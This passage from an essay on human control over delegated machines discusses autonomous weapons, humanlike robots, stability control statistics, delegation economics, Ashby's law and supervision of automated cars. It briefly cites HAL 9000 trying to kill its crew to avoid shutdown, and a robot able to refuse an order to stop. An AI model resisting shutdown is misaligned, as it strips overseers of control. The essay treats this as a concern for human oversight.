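"Order" here includes entering a mission into a machine. The third condition excludes a chauffeur who goes to the station every Friday whatever his passenger says, and the car that drives to the gym whatever it is told.

Himmelreich was replying to the argument that nobody is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills people it shouldn't have, because the commander had no control over it. He imagines a drone with orders to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It mistakes some surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. The commander didn't control whether the drone bombed those soldiers, because in similar situations the same order would have led it to bomb others, or nobody. But the commander did control whether there was an armed drone on patrol that might bomb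 someone. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controlled the risk and has to answer for taking it. He compares this to a mountain rescue in which a commander sends rangers after an injured climber, and the climber and one of the rangers die. That commander may have made the right decision, but still owes people an explanation.

Suppose a soldier obeys an order to bomb a compound, but would have refused if he had seen a child in the yard. If the situation with the child is relevantly similar to the actual one, the second condition fails and the commander didn't control whether the bombing took place, even though the soldier followed the order. Otherwise, the commander may well have had control. Himmelreich doesn't say how to decide which situations are relevantly similar, so his definition leaves the case open.

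Counting many situations as similar has an odd implication. If they include situations where a cyclist is in the way, Ruth has less control with a decent chauffeur, who would refuse to turn right, than with a reckless one, who would turn anyway. One solution is to describe the result more carefully. Ruth controls whether the car turns right if the way is clear, which is all she wanted, even though she doesn't control whether it turns right. Himmelreich can accept this because his definition allows results that contain an "or", such as the drone bombing somebody or nobody.

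The same solution also works for a terrible chauffeur. If he refuses whenever he has slept badly, Ruth has robust control over whether he either turns right or refuses, but that control is of no use to her. The exceptions have to fit her plan, as an exception for cyclists does. The commander's control over risk has the same problem. "The drone is out there and bombs somebody or nobody" covers nearly everything that could happen after the launch, so controlling that outcome amounts to little more than controlling the launch. That may be enough to make the commander answerable, which is all that Himmelreich needs, but it isn't much control over the drone.

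The word "every" also makes the definition very strict. Under it, Ruth has no control over the turn if her chauffeur would disobey in one similar situation out of a thousand, whereas Shepherd's success rate would put her control at 0.999. The rate is clearly more sensible for a trip to the station, but the stricter standard is easier to defend for an order to cease fire, where one disobedient unit could restart a war.

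In either case, the person giving the order needs some idea of what will follow. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that the ethical problem with AI weapons is that their behaviour may not be predictable enough, since the law of war requires commanders to be able to foresee the effects of the weapons they use. Himmelreich's reply to a similar worry is that anyone can foresee that mistakes will happen. But a commander can weigh the risk against the purpose of the mission only with more specific knowledge, such as that one strike in a thousand will hit the wrong people. A commander who knows only that something might go wrong still controls whether to launch. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, wants to prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but thinks that some with a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, may be acceptable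 under strict conditions. If that person can call off each strike in time, they control the particular bombing as well as the risk.

### When the intermediary is a person, or looks like one

The chauffeur's freedom to refuse makes Ruth's control less reliable, but it is also part of what makes it acceptable, because a chauffeur who could never refuse would be a slave.

Discussions of AI usually treat control as good because it keeps people safe. Nyholm argues that some control is also good or bad in itself, and that this affects how people should feel about controlling robots. He thinks self-control is often good in itself, or part of something that is, such as dignity, while control over another adult is bad in itself. If an AI system works as an extension of its user's agency, controlling it resembles self-control, and a hospital or police force that keeps its AI systems working toward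 its own goals also shows a kind of self-control. But if a robot looks and behaves like a human being, complete control over it resembles control over a person.

Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he objects mainly to what the control would represent, rather than to any wrong done to the robot. He makes the same point about violence against humanlike robots, which he thinks can glamorise violence against people. It also matters whom the robot resembles. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro has built a robotic copy of himself, and his control over it might seem like self-control. Most people would be much less comfortable if a stranger built a copy of them and made it do whatever he liked.

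This leads to what Nyholm calls a control dilemma, since it may be unsafe to lack control over humanlike robots and morally problematic to have it. He suggests building them only when there is a strong reason. Tesla's humanoid robot, which Elon Musk presented as a machine for boring and repetitive tasks, doesn't need a human form, whereas Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children, may need one. When people do build humanlike robots, Nyholm suggests controlling them in a way that shows some distaste for the control.

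The philosopher Daniela Vacek made two objections in 2023. The first is that hardly anybody wants complete control over anything as complicated as a person or an advanced AI system. Even a jealous partner who wants to decide what someone wears doesn't want to decide how often they blink. People want considerable control, by which Vacek means control that is extensive and robust enough for the situation. The second is that considerable control over people is often fine. Employers, teachers and heads of research projects all have it, and would do their jobs badly without it. It has limits. For example, an employer may check someone's work but not interfere with their religion. If control over real people can be harmless, then control over a robot isn't wrong merely because the robot represents a person. Vacek thinks Nyholm still has to explain why the owner of a humanlike robot resembles a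 toxic partner more than a reasonable boss.

The first objection changes less than it seems to, and Vacek accepts that considerable control is enough to raise the dilemma. The second is stronger, but it depends on how closely a robot's position resembles an employee's. An employee has agreed to the job and can resign. Children can't leave their families, but parents are supposed to use their control for the child's benefit and give it up as the child grows. An owner who buys a humanlike robot that can never refuse or leave, and uses it purely for their own convenience, doesn't much resemble a boss or a parent. Vacek raises but doesn't settle whether a robot could be seen as handing over control voluntarily. Designers could give it the power to refuse, which would make the relationship look better, but it might then also refuse an order to stop.

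## When handing over a task increases control, and when it loses it

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, think that someone who hands over a task to a machine may end up with more control than before. They think the fear of losing control is often misplaced, because a lack of direct, conscious control is not in itself a reason to be afraid of a machine. They begin with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and probably the most famous machine that refuses to stop. HAL does its work faster and better than the crew could, until it malfunctions. When the crew decide to switch it off, it tries to kill them all so that it can finish the mission in its own way. The two philosophers use HAL because people have both attitudes to machines in general: they are glad of the help and afraid of losing control.

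Di Nucci (2020) calls this problem the control paradox in *The Control Paradox*. People often introduce a new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that it is taking control away from them. He sees something similar in politics, where voters hand power to representatives and experts to have the country run well, and then feel powerless, which can lead them to populism.

### Control and controlling

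The argument depends on separating control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity that includes watching, concentrating and making corrections. A person can have control without doing any of these. Most adults control their steps simply because they have mastered walking, and they hardly ever think about their feet. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio contrast this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a mountaineer who crosses icy rocks in the dark in a high wind and has to think about every step. The mountaineer does far more controlling than someone walking on a pavement, but probably has less control.

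A person can also put a lot of effort into controlling something without having control of it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio imagine a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night and finds out in the morning that robbers came in from underneath. Similarly, someone who can't play tennis can concentrate hard on the ball and on their own arm and still have no control over where the shot goes.

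Delegation means handing the activity of controlling to something else, which may be part of one's own body. A good tennis player no longer looks at the racket, because trained coordination guides it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that players can stop looking because their tennis has improved, so having more control leads them to do less controlling.

This explains why experts give the racket less attention, but it doesn't yet show that delegation gives anyone control. A beginner who stops looking at the racket has delegated just as much, but misses the ball. Experts can attend to the opponent instead, which may improve their game further, but they had to become competent first.

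The lights in the philosophers' office corridor are a better example. They come on automatically when someone walks through the door. Because the system makes up for laziness and forgetfulness, the staff arguably have more control over their electricity use than before. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish this from a weaker claim, that handing over the activity of controlling need not reduce people's control. They don't choose between the two claims, because the weaker one is enough to answer people who distrust a technology merely because a machine does the controlling.

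The stronger claim is true of the lights for some results but not others. Suppose the staff want the lights on when someone is in the corridor and off otherwise. If they achieved this 70 percent of the time with the switch and achieve it 98 percent of the time with the sensor, their control, on Shepherd's measure, has risen from 0.70 to 0.98. But a staff member who wants to stand in the dark corridor and look at the stars could easily do so with the switch, and now can't. A device increases people's control over the result its designers had in mind, but may reduce their control over other results.

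People also sometimes delegate a task to a device for reasons other than the device being better at it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio mention in a note that a department might get automatic lights because of commercial pressure, and then nothing guarantees that the staff gain any control.

### A meeting or an off switch

After handing over an activity, people have to keep overall control of the system that now performs it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that what this takes varies from case to case. The staff chose automatic lights at a department meeting and could reverse that decision at another, so they still have control. If the university's administrators had chosen the lights and the staff had no say, the staff would have no control over the lights, however much they liked them.

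Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the staff can control the lights even without a button that turns the automatic system off. They imagine a visitor who complains that a different system would save more energy. The staff couldn't reasonably answer that the matter is out of their hands because there is no button. They would have to admit that they could do something about it, and offer to raise it at the next meeting.

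Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio don't claim that handing over a task always increases control. If a political leader approves the use of autonomous drones that nobody can shut down, the leader may be responsible for what the drones do but no longer controls them.

They give no rule for when a system needs an off switch, and say exact criteria are hard to establish. Their two examples suggest considering how much harm the system could do before anyone could reverse the decision to use it. If the corridor lights waste electricity, they do so for a few weeks until the department next meets, but a drone that attacks the wrong target can kill people in minutes.

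Even for the lights, the answer may be too generous. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio admit that it seems right partly because the lights already do what everyone wants. If the lights began to flash all day, the staff would want a switch immediately, and having to wait three weeks for a meeting wouldn't feel much like control. Robust control has to survive that sort of change, so the staff's control over the lights looks rather fragile.

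Another objection is that a drone can go wrong in ways that a person's own body can't, and that people know their bodies much better than any machine. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reply that bodies malfunction too, perhaps less predictably than machines, since nobody designed them. They add that people can be ignorant of their own psychology, and cite experiments in which words associated with old age made people walk more slowly without noticing. They knew that attempts to repeat such experiments had caused controversy, so their argument doesn't depend on them. Sleepwalking shows more clearly how much a body can do without its owner's knowledge.

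### When a routine runs without its owner

People can delegate control of their behaviour to a script, which is a well-practised routine such as driving to work. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio warn that direct, conscious control is better if the script might conflict with the person's goals, or if an outsider might take over the automatic behaviour while the person isn't paying attention.

The case of Kenneth Parks, described by Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017) in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, illustrates how badly things can go when someone loses direct conscious control. Early on 23 May 1987, Parks, a Canadian, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Then he drove to a police station and said, in great confusion,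 that he had probably killed someone. A court acquitted him because he had been sleepwalking.

Parks seems to have driven well. He passed at least four sets of traffic lights, must have dealt with other cars, and found the right house. Lawyers usually classify a sleepwalker's behaviour as involuntary, like a fit, but Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci argue that this can't be right for behaviour so long and coordinated, which drew on Parks's skills and knowledge of the route. They accept the acquittal, but think the people he hurt could legitimately feel some resentment towards him.

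The philosopher Neil Levy has suggested that sleepwalkers turn violent when something interrupts their script and they take it for a threat. If that happened to Parks, his routines worked until he met a situation he had not practised, and then they failed terribly.

People who are awake often drive almost as automatically. Someone who means to go to the shops on a Saturday may get halfway to the office before noticing. They can then turn round because they kept standby control while driving out of habit. Parks was asleep and didn't have that control. His ability to drive made things worse, because without it he wouldn't have reached the house.

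The warning about outsiders applies much more to machines than to bodies. Priming, if it works at all, might make a person walk a little more slowly. An intruder who gets into the software that controls a building's lights could turn them all off, and could perhaps do the same in a thousand buildings that use the same software. With ordinary switches, the intruder would have to visit every corridor. So the comparison between body and machine is weakest on this point, which Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio raise themselves, though they defend the comparison well against the other objections.

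### Software that adjusts a driver's commands

Cars provide a large-scale test of whether delegation can increase control. Many cars have software that adjusts the driver's commands, and researchers have counted crashes among similar cars with and without it.

Electronic stability control continuously monitors how well a car responds to the driver's steering, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk* (2013). If the car starts to spin, or ploughs straight on when the driver is trying to turn, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring the car back to the intended path. The driver often doesn't notice. No driver could brake individual wheels unaided, because an ordinary car has one brake pedal for all four.

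In *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, Webb (2025) examined police-reported US crashes from 2013 to 2015 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency had identified 136 models that gained stability control without other safety changes at the same time, so Webb could compare the same models with and without it. Stability control cut the risk of a single-vehicle crash that begins with a rollover by 47.7 percent, after adjusting for speed and vehicle type.

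The effect on fatal crashes varies greatly by crash type. Kahane (2014) used a similar comparison in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* and found the following.

| Type of fatal crash | Cars | Pickups, SUVs and vans |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, beginning with a rollover | 59.5% fewer | 74.0% fewer |
| One vehicle, other types, such as hitting a tree | 31.3% fewer | 45.5% fewer |
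| Several vehicles, with this driver at fault | 16.1% fewer | 16.1% fewer |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle | No significant change | No significant change |

The last row is consistent with how the system works. Kahane explains that in most fatal collisions with pedestrians, the driver hadn't lost control of the car's direction beforehand. Stability control corrects a car that isn't going where the driver steers it, so it can't help when the car is already following the steering. *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk*, the study behind the department's summary, estimated a 33 percent reduction in risk across all fatal crashes in the United States over ten years.

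The crash figures for stability control are good evidence that drivers gained control by handing over part of the task. The system follows the driver's steering and leaves the route and destination to the driver, and hardly any drivers intend to roll over. Fewer crashes do not always mean more control, since a car that wouldn't start would never crash either.

Anti-lock brakes are a harder case. In an emergency, the average driver brakes so hard that the wheels lock. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead even when the driver turns the steering wheel. Anti-lock brakes detect a wheel that is about to lock, release its brake, and reapply it, many times a second. The driver presses the pedal for full braking, and the system supplies a little less so that the driver can still steer.

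This worked very well on test tracks with expert drivers. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) studied crashes on American roads from 1995 to 2007. Anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for pickups, SUVs and vans. On wet, snowy or icy roads, drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes caused 37 percent fewer collisions with other vehicles. But the overall effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 13 percent fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, but 9 percent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. On slippery roads, where the system is most likely to act, they had 34 percent more of these run-off-road deaths.

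Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation for the extra crashes. In the early 1990s the increase had been 28 percent, and many drivers didn't know that they should keep their foot on the pedal. Safety campaigners then spent years telling people to "stomp, stay, and steer", and the increase shrank. This suggests that people had been using the brakes wrongly, but doesn't prove it. There is little evidence that drivers instead became more reckless because they trusted the brakes. When NHTSA researchers observed cars on the road, those with anti-lock brakes weren't going significantly faster than the others.

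Another possibility is that the drivers had gained some control they couldn't use well. Steering has no effect when the wheels are locked, but anti-lock brakes let drivers steer while braking. On a wet road, even moderate steering while braking can make the car swing sideways, which stability control can correct but anti-lock brakes alone usually can't. Kahane and Dang estimated what would happen to fatal run-off-road crashes in cars with both systems by combining their own figure with an earlier estimate that stability control cuts such crashes by 36 percent. The result is 1.09 × 0.64, or about 0.70, a 30 percent reduction.

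So whether delegating part of the braking increased a driver's control seems to have depended on the driver as well as the brakes. Someone who had learned on an older car had outdated knowledge of what the pedal did, rather like Emma's outdated knowledge of her music.

### Delegating to someone with slightly different goals

Unlike a stability control system, a person who is given a task often has goals that conflict with those of the person delegating it. Economists have a simple model of when delegating to such a person is worthwhile. Bengt Holmström began this line of research in his 1977 doctoral thesis, and Wouter Dessein took it further in 2002.

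Suppose Nora's roof is leaking and the right amount to spend on repairs is somewhere between nothing and $10,000, with every amount equally likely. Only the builder, who has inspected the roof, knows the right amount, but he likes big jobs and would always spend a bit too much. Call the right amount x, measured in units of $10,000 so that it lies between 0 and 1, and suppose the builder would choose x + b. Nora's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and x, so overspending and underspending are equally bad, and an error of $2,000 is four times as bad as an error of $1,000.

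If Nora decides for herself, her best choice is to order $5,000 worth of repairs. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. If she leaves it to the builder, he is always wrong by exactly b, and she loses b². Delegation is therefore better if b² is less than 1/12, or b is under about 0.29. She should put up with a builder who overspends by up to about $2,900, because her own guess is typically wrong by that much.

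She could also ask the builder how bad the roof is and then decide for herself, which is the option Dessein compared with delegation. But Nora knows he will exaggerate. If b is 0.1, the most she can get from him is a rough answer, "under $3,000" or "over $3,000". He will give that answer honestly, but a finer scale would give him more room to exaggerate, and she would stop believing him. She then spends the middle of the range he names, and her average loss is about 0.031, three times what it would be if she let him decide. In this model, delegating is better than asking whenever his answer would tell her anything.

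A better option is for Nora to let the builder decide how much to spend, up to a limit. She can't just tell him to spend $1,000 less than he wants to, because she would never know whether he had. But she can enforce a limit, and the best one is 1 − b, which is $9,000 when b is 0.1. The builder reaches it only when the right amount is over $8,000. In those cases the right amount is $9,000 on average, so the limit is as good a guess as Nora could make.

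The loss has two parts. When x is below 1 − 2b, which happens in a share 1 − 2b of cases, the builder is below the limit and Nora loses b² as before. In the remaining share, 2b, he spends 1 − b, which is off by anything from nothing to b, and the average squared error is b²/3. Together this comes to

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

for any b up to 1/2. The table shows Nora's average loss for a builder who wants $1,000 too much and for one who wants $4,000 too much.

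| Nora's choice | b = 0.1 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without seeing the roof | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask the builder, then decide | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Let the builder decide | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Let the builder decide, up to 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.0747 |

With the greedier builder, full delegation is about twice as bad as guessing, and asking him is useless because he would give the same answer whatever the roof was like. Delegation with a limit of $6,000 is still slightly better than guessing, but he spends exactly $6,000 in four cases out of five, so Nora has left him little to decide. Once b reaches 0.5, the limit is $5,000 and he always spends all of it, so the result is the same as if Nora had chosen the amount herself.

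The model leaves out a lot that matters in practice. For example, it assumes that the builder judges the roof perfectly. If he also makes honest mistakes, typically of about $3,000 in either direction, the loss from full delegation is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 even when b is only 0.1. Nora would then do better to guess, even though the builder wants almost the same thing she does.

It also assumes that Nora knows b, and that it never changes. Parks is a reminder that something can work well nearly every time and then go disastrously wrong. Suppose a different builder has no bias, but in one job out of a thousand a slip in an order form makes him spend $200,000 too much. The average loss from full delegation is then 20²/1000, or 0.4, which is far worse than guessing. A limit of $10,000 would never affect his ordinary jobs, and would reduce the average loss to about 0.0003. A limit can therefore be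 worth having even for an agent who is almost always right, provided the agent can't ignore it. This is one reason to restrict what an AI agent may do without permission.

Nora might also get a second quote, inspect the work or refuse to pay. The model doesn't include these options, and adding them might make delegation look even better.

### Having enough responses

While the economists' model concerns who should make a choice, the law of requisite variety concerns how many different choices a controller needs to have available. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and variety, in its simplest sense, is the number of different states something can be in.

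Suppose someone wants to keep a room at 20 degrees, and one of four things may change its temperature. In the middle column, the heating and cooling unit has only two settings, one that warms the room by 2 degrees and one that cools it by 2 degrees. In the last column, the unit has four settings.

| Disturbance | With no response | With two settings | With four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cold night (−3) | 17 | Warm by 2: 19 | Warm by 3: 20 |
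| An open door (−1) | 19 | Warm by 2: 21 | Warm by 1: 20 |
| A few guests (+1) | 21 | Cool by 2: 19 | Cool by 1: 20 |
| Strong sun (+3) | 23 | Cool by 2: 21 | Cool by 3: 20 |

Without a response, the room can end up at four different temperatures. Two settings can reduce this to two at best, and getting the same temperature every time takes four settings. Ashby's phrase for this is "only variety can destroy variety", as quoted by the Cybernetics Society.

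Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a general version:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in whatever the regulator is supposed to keep steady. K is buffering, such as thick walls, which weakens disturbances without responding to them. To subtract varieties, we have to measure them in bits, so four possibilities count as 2 bits and two possibilities as 1. In the middle column, 2 − 1 − 0 leaves 1 bit, or two temperatures.

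The law of requisite variety assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different results, which isn't always true. A roof keeps out both rain and hail without a separate response to each, and this effect can be included in the formula only as buffering. The law also gives only the minimum variety needed for control, which isn't always enough. A temperature control unit with four settings and a broken thermometer has plenty of variety but can't reliably select the right setting.

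Ashby's law helps to explain why drivers gain so much from stability control. If each brake could only be on or off, a driver with one pedal would have two responses to a skid, while software that can brake each wheel separately would have 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Some skids need one of the 14 that the driver lacks, and the driver couldn't control those alone, however hard they concentrated.

Ashby also described how to recognise a good regulator. In a passage reprinted in *Regulation In Biological Systems* (2019), he chooses which of two water baths to buy by testing each for a day against similar disturbances and comparing their temperature records. The better bath's record reveals less about what disturbed it. A perfect regulator would produce a flat line, because its function is to block information about the disturbances from reaching the thing it protects.

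Someone who delegates to a good regulator therefore can't tell from the result how much it is correcting. For example, a driver whose stability control has corrected six skids this winter may think the tyres are fine.

### Setting the dial

Ashby argued that even if a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances, a person can indirectly control something much more complicated than themselves. The person chooses a target for a regulator, and the regulator deals with the disturbances. If the regulator does this perfectly, the person has complete control over the result without responding to any of the disturbances. For Ashby, the device's regulation makes the person's control possible, which is close to what Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argued nearly sixty years later.

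As a rough calculation, suppose that one of the four disturbances in the table affects the room every minute, and that each is equally likely. A person who responded to all of them would need 2 bits of choice a minute, or 2,880 bits a day. With the device, the person only chooses one of 16 temperatures on a dial, which takes 4 bits, once. The law still holds, because the device makes all 2,880 bits' worth of responses. Its designers chose those responses in advance, and the device supplies them as a crane's engine supplies the force when its operator lifts a car.

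Ashby wanted to take this further and amplify regulation, so that a person could get much more regulation out of a machine than they put in. The designer of a thermostat has to work out its responses beforehand. With Ashby's machine, the homeostat, the designer specified only what counted as stable, and the machine changed its internal settings until it found some that worked. *The ECCO System* describes this as the difference between a fixed structure and a structure that can vary within a fixed plan. The homeostat's designer has even less to do, but also knows less about how the machine will do its job.

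A person who controls something this way depends on the device's designers having planned for whatever happens. If a fifth disturbance occurs, such as a fire, the heating and cooling unit has no response to it, and turning the dial won't help. The person then needs their own responses, and Ashby's law applies to them too.

An off switch adds only one response, so it helps only with failures for which "off" is the right answer. It would be enough if the lights flashed all day, but if they failed to come on at night, the staff would need a switch that turns them on. The department has many more options at a meeting, where it can decide to repair the sensor, move it or buy a different system, but it can't do any of these the same night.

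## Supervising an automated car

In the simplest form of standby control, a driver controls a car without doing anything to it. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the driver still guides the car, because they are prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively.

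In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a driving lesson in which the instructor has his own set of controls. The student, Sally, turns right. The instructor is content to let her, but if she had tried to go anywhere else, he would have steered the car to the right himself. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that Sally guides the car even though she couldn't have made it go another way. They focus mostly on Sally because they want to know whether people can be responsible for something they couldn't have avoided, but anyone who supervises an automated car is in the instructor's position.

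Suppose Sally drifts towards a parked van. The instructor has to notice the drift and understand it, which includes judging whether Sally is about to correct it herself. He also needs enough time to act before they reach the van, and a brake that works. If he lacks any one of these, he has no more control over the drift than a passenger would. Frankfurt's driver meets all four conditions with almost no effort, since the hill is short and nobody else is driving. A person who supervises an automated car for hours may find each of them much harder to meet.

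### Five arrangements

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises the scale. At levels 0 to 2, the person at the wheel counts as the driver and has to supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives, but the person has to take over when prompted. At levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to take over, though a level 4 car can drive itself only in certain places or conditions.

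The levels describe how people and cars divide the work. The table compares five arrangements by what the person controls directly.

| Arrangement | What the person controls directly | What the person has to do | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | The wheel and pedals | Everything | The driver is tired or makes a mistake |
| Driver assistance that someone must watch (level 2) | Whether the system is on, and the wheel and pedals after stepping in | Watch all the time and notice errors unprompted | The driver stops watching |
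| Automation that asks for a takeover (level 3) | The same, but mostly after a request | Respond within several seconds | The request comes late, or never |
| Remote driving | The wheel and pedals, through a data link | Everything, from a video picture | The picture or the command arrives late |
| Remote assistance (level 4) | The answer or suggestion they send | Reply when the car asks for help | The answer is wrong, or the car doesn't ask |

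A remote driver controls the car as an ordinary driver does, but through a data link, so the control is less direct. Remote assistance is more like having a chauffeur, because the car interprets the advice, decides whether to follow it and does all the driving. A passenger may still be able to tell a driverless taxi to stop, as in Yampolskiy's example, but nobody relies on passengers to supervise the taxi.

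### Watching a car that rarely goes wrong

People are bad at watching something that hardly ever needs them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine takes over the routine work, it leaves the rare failures to a person who now has less practice and less reason to pay attention. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) cites several driving studies for the view that distraction is almost unavoidable when a task demands too little.

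In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported on a small group of volunteers who drove a Volvo that could keep itself in the middle of its lane. After a month of using this feature, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as they had been at the start.

Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. They had noticed it but didn't realise the car wouldn't avoid it. Sally's instructor could make the same mistake, especially with a pupil who had driven perfectly all morning.

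American regulators found crashes on public roads that fit this pattern. When they closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, they counted 211 crashes in which the front of the car hit something and an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in more than half of the crashes where they could estimate this. These figures show that a driver can have time and a working brake and still not use them. They don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the times drivers stepped in and avoided a crash.

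A better car may therefore be no safer. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, and a nervous driver catches 99 percent of them. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the software so that the car makes a mistake only once every 10,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and now catches 90 percent, one mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles. The manufacturer can avoid this by making the car good enough to need no supervisor, or by keeping the driver attentive, perhaps with a camera that tracks their eyes. But such a camera would not have flagged Victor's drivers, because they were looking at the road.

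### How far a car travels during a takeover

A level 3 car alerts the driver when they need to take over, so it doesn't rely on them to notice a problem. The driver then has to stop what they are doing, look at the road, work out what is happening and act.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to take back control from an automated car. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

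Eriksson and Stanton reviewed an earlier and smaller set of studies in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) and found that drivers took about three seconds on average to take over. Most of those experiments put the driver under time pressure. In their own simulator, they asked 26 people to take over when nothing was wrong. The median was about 4.6 seconds for those who had been watching the road and about 6.1 for those who had been reading. The slowest person took nearly 26 seconds.

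These times are easier to judge as distances. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 30.6 metres every second.

| Time until the driver takes control | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m |
| 3 seconds, the rough average in the earlier studies | 92 m |
| 6.1 seconds, the median after reading | 186 m |
| 10 seconds | 306 m |
| 25.7 seconds, the slowest driver in the simulator | 785 m |

The driver may then have to stop. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, takes another 67 metres from this speed. The car therefore travels about 160 metres in total if the driver takes three seconds to respond, and about 250 metres if the driver was reading and takes 6.1 seconds.

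Takeover requests also shouldn't be designed around the average, because a request that leaves three seconds will be too short for roughly half of drivers if they resemble the participants. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping normally require the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after a request before it begins an emergency stop. Even ten seconds would have been too short for the slowest person in the simulator, although they might have hurried if they had seen a reason to.

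Even a long warning depends on the car detecting that it needs help. To give a driver who is reading 6.1 seconds' warning and room to stop, the car has to detect a problem 250 metres ahead. It can do this for the end of a motorway, which is on the map. If it misclassifies a lorry across the road as a bridge, nothing triggers a warning. If the driver is reading, as level 3 allows, they won't notice the lorry either.

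### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving test car. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

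Once the software recognised an emergency, it waited one second before it could brake, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. This left Vasquez as the main protection against the kind of mistake the software made. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she looked up only about a second before the impact.

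At the speed it was travelling, the car would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had a working brake but didn't notice the danger, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about the boredom of the job. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

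In 2019 prosecutors said they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is hard to excuse completely, since she could have put her phone away. But Uber controlled much more, including the software, the disabled brakes and the decision to have one person watch alone for hours. Mecacci and colleagues argue that people deserve less blame if they had no fair opportunity to do what others required of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Vasquez had more power to prevent the crash than that phrase suggests, though less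 than her job description implied.

### Advising a driverless car

Driverless cars can send requests for help to people working remotely. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask what these people do.

Most of the companies that replied said their staff only advise. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, a truck might send staff a request for help with an unusual road closure. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, staff can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes but would not usually make.

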